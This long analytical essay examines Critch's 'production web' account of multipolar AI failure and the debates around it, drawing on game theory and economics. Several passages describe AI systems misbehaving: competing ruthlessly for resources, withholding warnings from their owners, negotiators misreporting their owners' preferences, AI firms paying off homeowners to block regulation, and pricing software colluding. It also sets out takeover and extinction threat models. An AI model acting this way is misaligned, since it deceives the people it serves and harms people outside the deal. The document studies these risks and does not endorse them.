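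Whether this is worrying depends on what the 0.9999 measures. If it is the chance that one decision is safe, the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error is enough to cause a catastrophe. But a million copies of the same program facing the same situation might either all fail or all succeed, in which case the chance that they all succeed is still 99.99 per cent. If 0.9999 is a score for how well a company serves people, there is no reason to multiply the scores, because a million companies that each score 0.9999 also average 0.9999.

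The multiplication fits best if errors build on one another. Suppose each version of the management software designs the next, and each new version keeps 99.99 per cent of the previous one's alignment. If nobody corrects the drift, alignment falls to half after about 6,900 versions. The table shows how far alignment falls between inspections if people check the software at regular intervals and fully restore its alignment each time.

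| Versions between corrections | Lowest level of alignment |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ |

Frequent corrections keep tiny errors tiny, however long the process runs. So the calculation shows only that imperfect alignment may lead to disaster if it goes uncorrected, which is why it matters so much whether boards would really give up their check-ins.

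Critch had considered whether a system could be aligned well enough to keep improving its own alignment, without a board to correct it. He doubted that this would work from a very wide range of starting points. He also doubted that anyone could define full alignment without considering what other people with a stake in the system would accept.

Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, though he thought the reality was messier than a single number could capture. He would have rated the production web's systems far below 0.9999, because in his view they know they could do something far better for their owners and don't care. He thought the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that this is true of them.

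### When ninety per cent is too little

One commenter tried to construct a case in which nearly aligned systems do terrible things together. In it, two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to their own control of resources. Their training taught them to settle into Nash equilibria, and their only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable.

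The commenter gave no payoffs, but some that work on a small scale are easy to find. Suppose each system can grab resources or leave them alone. Each grab does 1 unit of harm to human values and moves 10 units of resources from the other system to the grabber. A system that grabs therefore gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the resources and loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the harm. It is better off by 0.1 whatever the other one does, so both grab. The resource transfers cancel out, human values suffer 2 units of harm, and each system ends at −1.8 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had grabbed.

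Repairing one of these systems so that it cares only about human values halves the harm, because the other still grabs. Repairing both removes it. They don't need to be perfect either, since any weight on human values above about 91 per cent is enough. In general, if a grab brings *g* units of resources and does *d* units of harm, a system leaves the resources alone when its weight on human values is greater than

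*g*/(*g* + *d*).

The required weight depends on how much there is to win.

| Resources gained per unit of harm | Weight on human values needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

In this example, Critch is right that how well aligned a system must be to be safe depends on its circumstances. Fiercer competition requires better alignment, so a government could make imperfectly aligned systems safe by reducing the prize, without changing the systems themselves. But the top row supports Christiano's view. If a grab would obviously do enormous harm for a small gain, even a system that cares very little about people will hold back. Nearly aligned systems could therefore cause a disaster only if the harm at each step were small or hard to foresee.

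The commenter who proposed the example was not convinced that real systems would behave this way. A system trained to do what people would approve of on reflection would join such a contest only if it expected them to approve. Systems that were bad at making deals might also be bad at acquiring resources, and could cripple each other before they ruined the planet.

So far, the weight of 0.1 on resources has been a flaw in the systems. Suppose instead that the owners share this preference, caring mostly about humanity and a little about being richer than the other owner. Two systems that represent them perfectly will then do the same harm, much as the robbers' loyal lawyers did. Engineers couldn't make the systems behave better without making them disobey their owners. The example leaves open whether such systems would agree to stop. Christiano accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically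 good at bargaining, but he and Carl Shulman expected advanced ones to help people avoid disasters that nobody wanted.

### Either repair might be enough

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah compared Critch's story with the one Christiano published in April 2021, and found them very similar and both reasonable descriptions of a plausible disaster. In Critch's story the disaster is mainly due to humanity's failure to coordinate, while in Christiano's it is due to AI systems that don't do what people intend. Shah thought that each problem made the disaster much more plausible, and that the story would stop being convincing if people eliminated either one or made it much less severe. Critch agreed.

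This makes the choice between the two explanations less important than one might expect from the long argument about it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that companies and governments fail to coordinate, and a 40 per cent chance that their systems are badly misaligned if they fail. The chance of both is 20 per cent. Halving either number reduces it to 10 per cent, even if the failure to coordinate is what makes misalignment likely. In practice, it matters more which number is easier to halve.

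Shah's best guess was that extra technical research would do more good in alignment than in cooperation. But he thought that, for any particular person, this mattered less than which subject interested them more. Critch warmly welcomed this. He said he had never meant to tell alignment researchers to stop, and that he objected to a field in which nearly everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

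Shah imagines aligning every AI system that matters, so his verdict doesn't mean that aligning one company's software would save anybody. A defender of RAAPs can therefore accept what he says and still insist that fixing any single system isn't enough.

Later reviews of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* continued a disagreement about emphasis. One reviewer, who ranked the post among the most important ever written on AI doom, valued it for showing that disaster doesn't require one agent to take over the world. The reviewer wrote, "It is not about agency," and said they had given the post to everyone they had mentored on alignment. Someone else replied that the post proved some important problems were unconnected with agency, but that the biggest problems were about agency, so the post distracted from them.

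Neither of them offered a way to compare the sizes of the two problems. The reply also contradicts the reviewer less directly than it seems to, because a danger can be real, and easy to miss for people used to thinking about single agents, without being the largest one.

### From companies to whole societies

In 2024, Critch extended the argument from AI systems to research on them. He called it a myth that technical advances in safety or alignment help humanity regardless of its circumstances. For example, a person can ask an obedient AI system to write code for an unsafe one. Critch said he knew of no simple rule for telling which technical work makes the world safer, so researchers have to think about who will receive their ideas and how they will be used.

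One commenter replied that this was a case of successful alignment with a bad outcome, not a failure to align AI. If the greatest danger is that nobody knows how to specify a goal that doesn't destroy the world, making systems obedient is likely to help even if some people misuse them. Another commenter thought hardly any human misuse could be worse than an uncontrolled superhuman system, but still expected most futures with controllable AI to end badly, with a few people using it to rule over whoever was left. These objections show that an alignment technique can be worth having without being sufficient, but they don't refute Critch, who denied only that alignment is sure to help.

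*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) expresses confidence that researchers can at least make AI follow an individual person's intentions, but worries about what happens once many people control superhuman systems of this kind. After a discussion that produced no solution its author found workable, the post concludes that humanity could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of these systems. On this view, the outcome depends heavily on the number of agents, even if it doesn't matter much who they are.

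Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues wrote the most detailed successor to Critch's story, *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to defend themselves in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this.

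Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, replied much as Kosoy and Christiano had replied to Critch, and cited them. He doubted that humanity would lose control in this way if developers could align individual systems at little extra cost. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

The reply is stronger against the production web than against *Gradual Disempowerment*. A loyal assistant can warn a citizen that her government no longer needs her, but she would have to act while her vote still had influence, because the assistant can't restore the government's need for her. Early warnings from millions of loyal assistants might well lead people to act in time, which is the best reason to think that alignment would help even here. But Greenblatt's objection is conditional on alignment costing little, and Critch and Christiano couldn't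 agree on how much it would cost to keep software in line with its owners.

### One system or all of them?

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "structural risk" only for harms that no change to a single person or system would have been enough to prevent. The contest between the two systems that grab resources meets this definition, because fixing one of them leaves half the harm in place, although fixing both would remove all of it. A disaster can therefore be structural in DeepMind's sense and still have a purely technical remedy, provided that everybody applies it.

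The paper also defines misalignment unusually. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer, who may not be its owner. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that the term excludes much of what other researchers have called alignment. They add that most harms from what Critch and David Krueger called failures of "multi-multi" alignment, in which many people rely on many systems, would count mainly as structural risks. The chief executive that keeps quiet about the reservoir is therefore misaligned if its developer wanted it to speak up. The case is a structural risk if the software was behaving as its developer intended and the harm came from what all the companies did together.

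A single disaster can belong to several of these categories. The production web is an example, because failed agreements between boards lead to misaligned software. In such cases, Shah and colleagues expect people to use the remedies for each category involved.

They leave structural risks out of scope, but they think technical work can help address them. If developers learn to align a system with whatever target they choose, a government can require systems to meet standards that are hard to write down exactly. For example, a regulator might require management software to report any serious threat to a city's water supply. That requirement would be useless if no developer knew how to build software that met it. Alignment research can therefore be part of the remedy, although alignment alone would not prevent the failure.

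### Getting aligned systems adopted

An aligned system protects nobody if companies prefer to buy another kind. In the contest over resources, suppose one owner installs a system designed to serve only human values while the other keeps the old kind. The first owner's system never grabs resources, so it loses 10 units to its rival. An owner who cares a little about wealth may therefore keep the old kind too, even if the aligned one is free.

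Critch and Christiano were closer on this point than on most others. Critch thought technology companies would try hard to make their systems do what they wanted whether or not he encouraged them, so a new researcher could do more good by working on cooperation. Christiano argued for working on alignment early because few people were doing it in 2021, a field takes time to grow, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to solve its problems at the last moment. He also thought that for many purposes people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems, as long as the systems seemed to do a good job and kept the board content. Commercial pressure might then not be enough to make them safe.

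Critch also expected companies to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to protect or improve their own competitive position, which is a much lower standard than being safe in an economy full of such systems. In his production web, people likewise require too little of each system before letting it continue. Each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they don't stop it, but the web as a whole is not aligned with humanity.

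If that is right, somebody other than the buyer has to raise the standard. In the discussion of Critch's 2024 argument, one commenter gave the example of seat belts and airbags, which became normal over many years through invention, gradual adoption and legal requirements. Engineers had to invent the seat belt before governments could require it, but inventing it wasn't enough to put one in every car.

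Governments had decades to do this for cars, and unsafe cars did not displace safe ones through competition. Kosoy thought that aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, so making it safe could not make it less capable. She suspected that nobody could fully meet that requirement, in which case people would have to make sure that aligned systems had a significant head start.

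## Would well-aligned AI systems negotiate their way out?

Suppose every company and government has an AI system that serves its owner well. The boards Critch describes might still be cancelling their check-ins while each wishes the others would stop. Could this continue if each board had a loyal and very capable negotiator?

A commenter under Critch's post asked why, if the automated chief executives can see where things are heading, one of them wouldn't explain this to its board, design a scheme that leaves everyone better off, and take it to the other companies. The commenter thought many of those companies would be looking for a scheme of their own. Critch wanted researchers to start inventing methods of bargaining and coordination now, but the commenter didn't see why well-aligned systems couldn't invent them later.

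Vanessa Kosoy added that people who could align a system with one owner could ask it to design cooperative systems, even if it wasn't cooperative itself. She also argued that an uncooperative system would have a reason to rebuild itself as a cooperative one if it saw even a small chance that its counterparts would do the same. She wanted more research on this, but thought that solving alignment might plausibly solve cooperation too.

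In the example of the robbers' lawyers, even a small chance that the other lawyer has changed might be enough to make changing worthwhile. Suppose Tanya's lawyer rebuilds itself so that it stays silent if it can verify that Cinque's lawyer has made the same change, and confesses otherwise. Tanya then serves one year if Cinque's lawyer has changed, and the two years she would have served anyway if it hasn't. Even if making the change is as bad for her as an extra week in prison, it is worthwhile when the chance that Cinque's lawyer has changed is better than 1 in 52. But the verification has to be reliable, because Tanya would serve three years if Cinque's lawyer only pretended to have changed and hers was fooled.

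A contract could do the same for a larger group. In the game with ten firms and human review, a contract that took effect only if all ten signed would raise each firm's payoff from −7 to 0. But the last firm to sign could demand up to 63 from the other nine, and if two firms try this at once, there may be no contract. Critch also cited antitrust law as a reason boards fail to bargain with each other. An agreement among rivals to slow down can look much like a cartel, so a loyal chief executive would probably want a government's approval before proposing it.

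### Shulman's handful of powers

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that governments would do much more than approve. He put the combined annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of over $130 trillion worldwide. On those figures, the two blocs produce about 42 per cent of the world's output. Their true share was probably well over half, because only the world figure appears to be adjusted for local prices. AI and computing are even more concentrated in these blocs.

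Shulman observed that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, they would warn leaders that unregulated AI havens would lead to the leaders' own deaths. The powers are few enough to strike a deal, strong enough to impose it on others, and rich enough to pay heavily for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Such a deal would block version 1c of the production web, in which countries that loosen their rules attract the companies and stricter countries have to follow.

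A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly argued that each major participant would have a superhuman adviser. Even an adviser that merely follows orders should give a warning if it foresees that an order will lead to disaster, and failing to do so would be an obvious design flaw.

Shulman expected leaders to listen because their own lives would be at stake. He thought their motives would be more like those that have so far prevented nuclear war than those that are supposed to make countries cut carbon emissions for the benefit of the whole world. Another commenter argued that the many nuclear near misses imply a strong pressure away from the worst outcome. If ten near misses had each had an even chance of becoming a war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been 1 in 1,024. That is some evidence of restraint, but it is weaker than it looks, because nobody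 would be left to count the near misses if one had ended in annihilation.

He conceded that the balance could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. He also conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to imagine competition among company boards ending in extinction without an extreme failure of alignment in both governments and companies.

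### Critch's odds

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up control over their companies' AI. Critch himself put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10 per cent or more, meaning that two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology, and let it become less safe, until humans die out against their will. He put the chance that a single agent takes over the world at about 3 per cent at most. He said both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments more willing to regulate technology companies.

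These are Critch's personal judgements, not results derived from a model. They don't directly answer the question about loyal negotiators, because the 10 per cent covers worlds with and without badly aligned systems. Shulman agreed that a disaster involving software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility. He would attribute many such disasters to somebody releasing a rogue system that outcompeted the others because its makers hadn't put resources into safety. He and Critch could therefore assign the same probability to such a disaster and still disagree about its cause. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

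Critch replied with the story of cultures A and B, in which the shift towards a culture of pure efficiency is too subtle to prompt the leaders to call a meeting. He also worried about who would negotiate. In his account, the parts of a company that become good at striking deals are the ones that competition has selected for speed and simplicity, and they care less about human survival than the company as a whole does. They grow inside the company, and each step they take looks good for it when considered alone.

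That reply partly drops the assumption that the systems are loyal. An adviser that served the whole company would notice that one of its departments was taking over. A subtle shift would not stay hidden for long, because an adviser able to add up the small steps could tell the leaders where they led. Critch is more convincing about the period before such advisers exist. Shulman largely agreed with him about that period, and thought the more important coordination problems would arise then, among the humans developing the systems.

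### A war that loyal systems start

AI advisers might also be loyal but mistaken. In *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, JesseClifton offered Shulman a new version of the flash war in which two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems, mistakenly believing them to be extremely competent at making them. The systems are mostly aligned with their governments. They adopt hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments. Either the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide their best hope is to leave the systems in charge, and the fighting continues until extinction or permanent collapse.

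Shulman's main doubt was that governments would hand over so much, irreversibly, to systems so incompetent. If AI is powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons on a hair trigger, he expected it not to be awful at forecasting the risk. Bargaining problems might still lead to mutual destruction, but the outcome shouldn't come as much of a surprise, because the AI should have been giving its leaders calibrated forecasts. (A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten.)

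JesseClifton was less sure. Leaders who saw their systems beat humans in many fields might wrongly assume that the systems were also better at avoiding wars, and competition might hurry leaders into using them before anyone had checked. States have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, that might only be because researchers had already done the work on cooperation that Shulman thought could wait, such as building realistic simulations of conflict for testing the systems.

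Calibration is particularly hard in a nuclear crisis, because nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have never happened. But a system that knew this should say so, and a cautious government would then leave the decision to launch with humans. The variant requires a system that is overconfident about its own judgement and a government that doesn't suspect this. That is possible, but it looks more like incompetence than a process that would end the same way whoever took part.

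Firm commitments can also ruin a deal between systems that are competent and want to be fair. In the same collection of comments, JesseClifton considers having AI systems commit in advance to settle disputes by a recognised bargaining rule, and names two. John Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two companies are dividing £100 million, of which company B can legally take at most £50 million. Nash's rule gives them £50 million each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A £67 million and B £33 million, so each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A's system has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B's to Nash's, they demand £117 million between them and there is no deal.

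The obvious remedy is to agree on a rule before the dispute starts. JesseClifton suggested that rival developers might train their systems together in simulated crises, even after release. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the exchange, agreed that this was possible but doubted it would happen without special effort, because rivals would be suspicious of such a proposal from each other. Evan Hubinger was more hopeful about disputes between humans with AI assistants, since he didn't expect humans to carry out crazy threats as much as a misaligned AI might.

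### Coase on the river

Economists have a version of the optimists' argument. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can often bargain over an externality themselves. Suppose a factory gains £60 by polluting a river, and a laundry downstream loses £100. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it £80 to stop, and both end up £20 better off. If the laundry has a right to clean water, the factory would pay at most £60 for permission to pollute, and the laundry will refuse because it would lose £100. The river stays clean in either case, and the law affects only who pays. The general result, known as the Coase theorem, holds if the rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, but Coase himself stressed that bargaining is often very costly.

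AI systems could greatly reduce that cost. Suppose the factory saves £60,000 by polluting, and 1,000 households downstream lose £100 each. An agreement to stop would be worth £40,000 in total. If including each household in the negotiations costs £50, the talks cost £50,000, which is more than the agreement is worth. If software can do it for £1 a household, the talks cost £1,000 and £39,000 of the gain remains.

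*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues (2025), takes its title from this hope. They expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to search, negotiate and enforce contracts, but also to create new problems, such as congestion when sending an offer costs almost nothing. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, describes the chapter as a rich and ambitious agenda running from consumer demand to market formation, but how much AI agents will improve the outcome remains an empirical question.

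Easy negotiation also leaves one problem in the river example unsolved. Each household does best if the other 999 pay the factory and it pays nothing. A loyal agent will notice this and, if it thinks it won't be caught, falsely report that its owner doesn't much mind the smell.

### What each side keeps to itself

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of secrecy can prevent good deals even between two people who can talk at no cost. In their model, only the seller knows what the item costs them, and only the buyer knows what it is worth to them. If the possible costs and values overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade. This assumes that either side may walk away and that no outsider puts in money.

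One could remove every reason to exaggerate by having the buyer pay the cost that the seller states and the seller receive the value that the buyer states. A buyer's statement would then affect whether it trades but not what it pays. But if the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else has to provide the other 0.3. Without that money, any workable set of rules has to let some good deals fail.

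How many fail depends on the numbers. Suppose that the cost and the value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. Under the best possible rules, trade happens only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, and the average gain is 9/64. The ratio is

(9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32, or about 84 per cent.

A simple procedure can do this well. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* asks (2/3)*c* + 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5, the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks 0.58, so they miss a deal worth 0.1. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail like this, but they are the least valuable ones.

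The negotiators in this model fail to reach a deal because each is loyal to its owner. If the buyer's negotiator had honestly offered 0.6, the deal would have gone through at about 0.59 and left the buyer with almost no gain. Owners on both sides who want the best results over many deals will therefore want negotiators that shade their offers. Better forecasting doesn't help unless it reveals what the other party knows.

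Still, losing 16 per cent of the possible gains leaves most of them intact, and the theorem applies only where the ranges of possible values overlap. Suppose everybody knows clean water is worth between 1 and 2 to a city, and a company saves at most 0.5 by taking it. A fixed price of 0.75 then suits both sides whatever their exact values. An agreement to avoid certain extinction is surely like that. Private information is a much bigger obstacle when each company's contribution to the danger is small and disputed, which is also when a deal would be easiest to enforce.

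The number of parties also matters. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a shared project needs everyone's consent, the chance that it goes ahead can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows that the project is worthwhile overall. The exception is a project for which even the least interested member would gladly pay an equal share. Their result seems to apply to a pact among hundreds of boards to slow down. It also supports Shulman's argument, though he didn't mention it, because a deal among a handful of governments needs far fewer parties to agree.

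### Promises that nobody will keep

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. The political scientist James Fearon used this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain why states fight. Because war is destructive, there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states miss it mainly because they have private information, which they have reason to misrepresent, or because they can't make binding promises.

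Suppose two countries dispute a territory that yields an income of 1 a year for two years. A war today would settle who owns it for both years and cost each side 0.1. Country A would win today with probability 0.8, but B is developing better AI, and next year A's chance will be only 0.2. By attacking now, A expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. Both would do better if B let A keep 0.8 of the income each year, since A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. Next year, however, B could expect 0.7 from a war of its own, so it won't settle for 0.2. In peace, A can get at most the whole income this year and 0.3 next year. That total of 1.3 is less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so A attacks.

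Nobody in this example is misinformed or disloyal. A's adviser would forecast the war accurately and recommend it. Shulman's calibrated forecasts would help the countries see such a war coming, but wouldn't make it less likely. If war reduced each side's payoff by 2 instead of 0.1, however, A would expect −0.4 from attacking and would keep the peace. Commitment problems cause wars that at least one side expects to survive in reasonable shape, so they don't undermine Shulman's comparison with nuclear deterrence. They are a serious worry if one country believes its AI could win quickly.

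In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu applies a similar argument to politics within a country. A political version of Coase's theorem would predict that rulers and citizens choose the policies that create the most wealth and then bargain over how to share it. Acemoglu argues that commitment problems prevent this. Courts can enforce a contract between two firms, but no higher authority can enforce the state's promises. If a ruler gives up power in return for a pension, the new rulers can cancel it. If he keeps power, he can't credibly promise not to use it.

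The people in the production web are in nearly this position. While the companies still depend on their customers and on governments, they could sincerely agree to look after humanity forever in exchange for freedom to automate. Once they are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, nobody can enforce the agreement. A loyal system might keep its word because its owner wants it to, but Acemoglu's point then applies to the owner.

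Optimists answer that AI could supply the missing enforcer. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese superintelligences together design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between their countries. If both sides could verify that such a system would enforce the treaty, A would have no reason to attack B in the example above.

### Negotiators that can read each other's code

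Software has one advantage over diplomats in negotiation, because it can show the other side exactly how it will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this in 2004 with a game in which players submit programs that can read each other's text before acting. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by replacing their own. Hadfield and Koh note that this makes mutual cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The simplest way is for both players to submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. A player who switches to a selfish program gains nothing, since the other side's program then defects too.

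That program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program's text would make it defect. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied more flexible programs in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022). These search for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, of what the other program will do. One design defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. A friendlier-looking design cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

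If the programs can search for long enough, two copies of the suspicious design cooperate and two copies of the trusting design defect, the opposite of what one would expect. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove that "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement. For two suspicious programs, take the statement "both programs cooperate". A short enough proof of it would lead each program to cooperate, which would make it true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so they cooperate. The same reasoning with the statement "both programs defect" shows that two trusting programs defect.

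The suspicious design is also hard to exploit, since it cooperates only when it has proved that the other side will. This result supports the optimists, although it came from Critch, who doubted them. He had argued in 2021 that technical inventions could improve cooperation, and gave blockchain "smart contracts", which carry out their terms automatically, as a mildly transformative example.

But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither owner gains by replacing only their own program. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection. The proofs also assume that the code each program reads is guaranteed to be the code that runs. Today's AI agents are huge neural networks, and nobody can prove much about what one will do by inspecting its parameters.

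The results are particularly clear evidence against agent-agnosticism, because replacing two suspicious programs with two trusting ones turns cooperation into defection, even though the game and its payoffs stay the same. If AI systems come to negotiate like this, the outcome could depend far more on details of their design than on a company's choice of chief executive.

### Choosing a stubborn negotiator

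Economists have begun to study what happens when owners can choose how their AI negotiators behave. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which language models bargained much as theory predicts for two sides that take turns making offers. In the standard version of that theory, where neither side has private information, the two sides agree immediately and waste nothing.

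Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that you can gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for an agreement than you are. People who hire human negotiators can only choose among the temperaments available, but Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent's owner may be able to give it almost any preferences. Negotiation then becomes a game in two stages, in which the owners first choose what their agents will want and the agents then bargain. Hadfield and Koh warn that the first stage could become a "race to the bottom" that destroys some of the gains.

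Suppose, with invented numbers, that two owners stand to share £100, and each can install a flexible agent or a stubborn one. Two flexible agents split the money equally. A stubborn agent gets £75 from a flexible one, which leaves the other owner £25. Two stubborn agents fail to agree 40 per cent of the time, so each owner can expect £30 on average.

| | Rival's agent is flexible | Rival's agent is stubborn |
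|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is flexible** | £50 | £25 |
| **Own agent is stubborn** | £75 | £30 |

A stubborn agent is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both owners install one and lose £20 each. Each agent is perfectly aligned in the sense that it wants exactly what its owner chose for it to want, so making either one more obedient would not change the outcome.

The result depends on each side seeing what kind of agent it faces, since a flexible agent gives way only because it recognises a stubborn one. Readable code therefore helps owners make threats as well as promises. Owners could avoid this result by installing agents that are flexible with flexible agents and stubborn with all others, or by handing the negotiation to a single mediator they both trust. But somebody has to propose either arrangement, and an owner who expects to win by being stubborn may refuse.

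### People with no seat at the table

A successful negotiation can be worse for everybody else than the failures to reach a deal discussed so far. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a fast version of the production web in which three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. They are excellent negotiators, and their agreement speeds up the destruction of everything people need.

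The same story contains something very like Coase's side payments. When cheap housing threatens the value of people's homes, the organisations give many owners free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses so that they won't demand regulation. The owners accept and think they have done well. They don't know that they are also giving up their chance to stop what comes next, and nobody compensates the people who will be alive later.

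Critch also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who imagined a businessman called Bob making a bargain of this sort with an AI system. Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future. Both prefer this to the alternative, but the rest of the world loses. Bob's AI is misaligned with humanity, but two loyal systems could reach a similar agreement for owners who don't care what happens after they die.

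Being present isn't enough either if you have too little to offer. Suppose that a company owns the right to a river and gains £60 from using it up, while the people downstream, who will die without it, own £20 between them. Even the best AI negotiator couldn't offer more than £20 on their behalf. Coase's argument that the outcome doesn't depend on who holds the right fails here, because if the people downstream owned the river, they wouldn't sell it at any price.

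Shulman's argument avoids most of this because the people negotiating would die too. It works less well for harms that leaders can escape, such as the slow impoverishment of people whose work and taxes their governments no longer need. Better bargaining among the powerful wouldn't protect those people and could leave them worse off. Hadfield and Koh note that pricing algorithms have learned to coordinate on high prices at their customers' expense.

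### What the proofs do for RAAPs

Critch's claim that a group can fail even when each member's AI is loyal has very good support, nearly all of it from economists and game theorists. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is agent-agnostic in a much stricter sense than anything in Critch's post, which offers only a few scenarios that end the same way. As long as the seller's possible costs and the buyer's possible values overlap, the theorem applies to any bargaining rules that let either side walk away and bring in no outside money, and to any two negotiators who serve their own side, however clever they are.

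Two popular objections are that RAAPs merely restate economics and that aligned systems would negotiate their way out. They are awkward to hold together, because economics gives several reasons why aligned systems might not negotiate their way out. A sceptic who holds both has to show that those reasons weaken when the alternative is extinction. The calculations with the fixed price for water and the very costly war suggest that some of them do, but the reasons weaken much less before the danger is plain.

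A defender of RAAPs can't simply adopt these results, because none of them contains a control loop. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain why a deal may fail, and Fearon explains why a promise may not hold, but neither shows that competition would undo a good agreement that was already being enforced. Critch expects repairs to be temporary, so he needs a model in which companies outside the agreement grow faster than those inside and eventually break it. Shulman's powers would try to prevent this by forcing outsiders to comply, and their success would depend on how cheaply an outsider can build a competitive system.

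## What happens in markets and experiments when the agents are changed?

Economists and computer scientists have in effect run substitution tests, though few had RAAPs in mind. The most useful tests replace the agents in a market but keep its customers and costs the same. Many concern prices, because researchers can often estimate what firms would charge under full competition and measure how far actual prices exceed that level.

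### One petrol station or both

In 2017, software that monitors rivals and changes prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied prices at every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this standard, most of them in mid-2017.

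The important comparison is between postcodes with two stations. The margin is the difference between the retail and the wholesale price.

| Stations with the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both of two | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |
| The only station in its postcode | No significant change |

Where both stations adopted, the increase is €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Its exact size is uncertain, since an earlier working paper by Assad gives 28 per cent. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), adds postcodes with three stations, where margins also rose only if every station adopted.

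If the software raised margins just by forecasting demand better, stations without a competitor should have gained as well. They did not, which rules out this simpler explanation.

The stations that adopted pricing software were not a random sample. A manager might buy it because local conditions are changing, and those conditions might also affect margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, since a brand's headquarters is unlikely to base its decision on one station's circumstances. A brand might have changed its pricing everywhere at the same time for some other reason, but then stations without competitors should have raised their margins too.

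The substitution test gives opposite answers for the two outcomes. Low margins persist when software replaces one of the two human price-setters, but not when it replaces both. High margins fail the test, because one station without the software seems to be enough to prevent them. Critch's stories would lead us to expect a lone abstainer to make no difference, whereas here it protects the customers. (This compares different postcodes. Nobody took the software away from a station to see whether margins fell again.)

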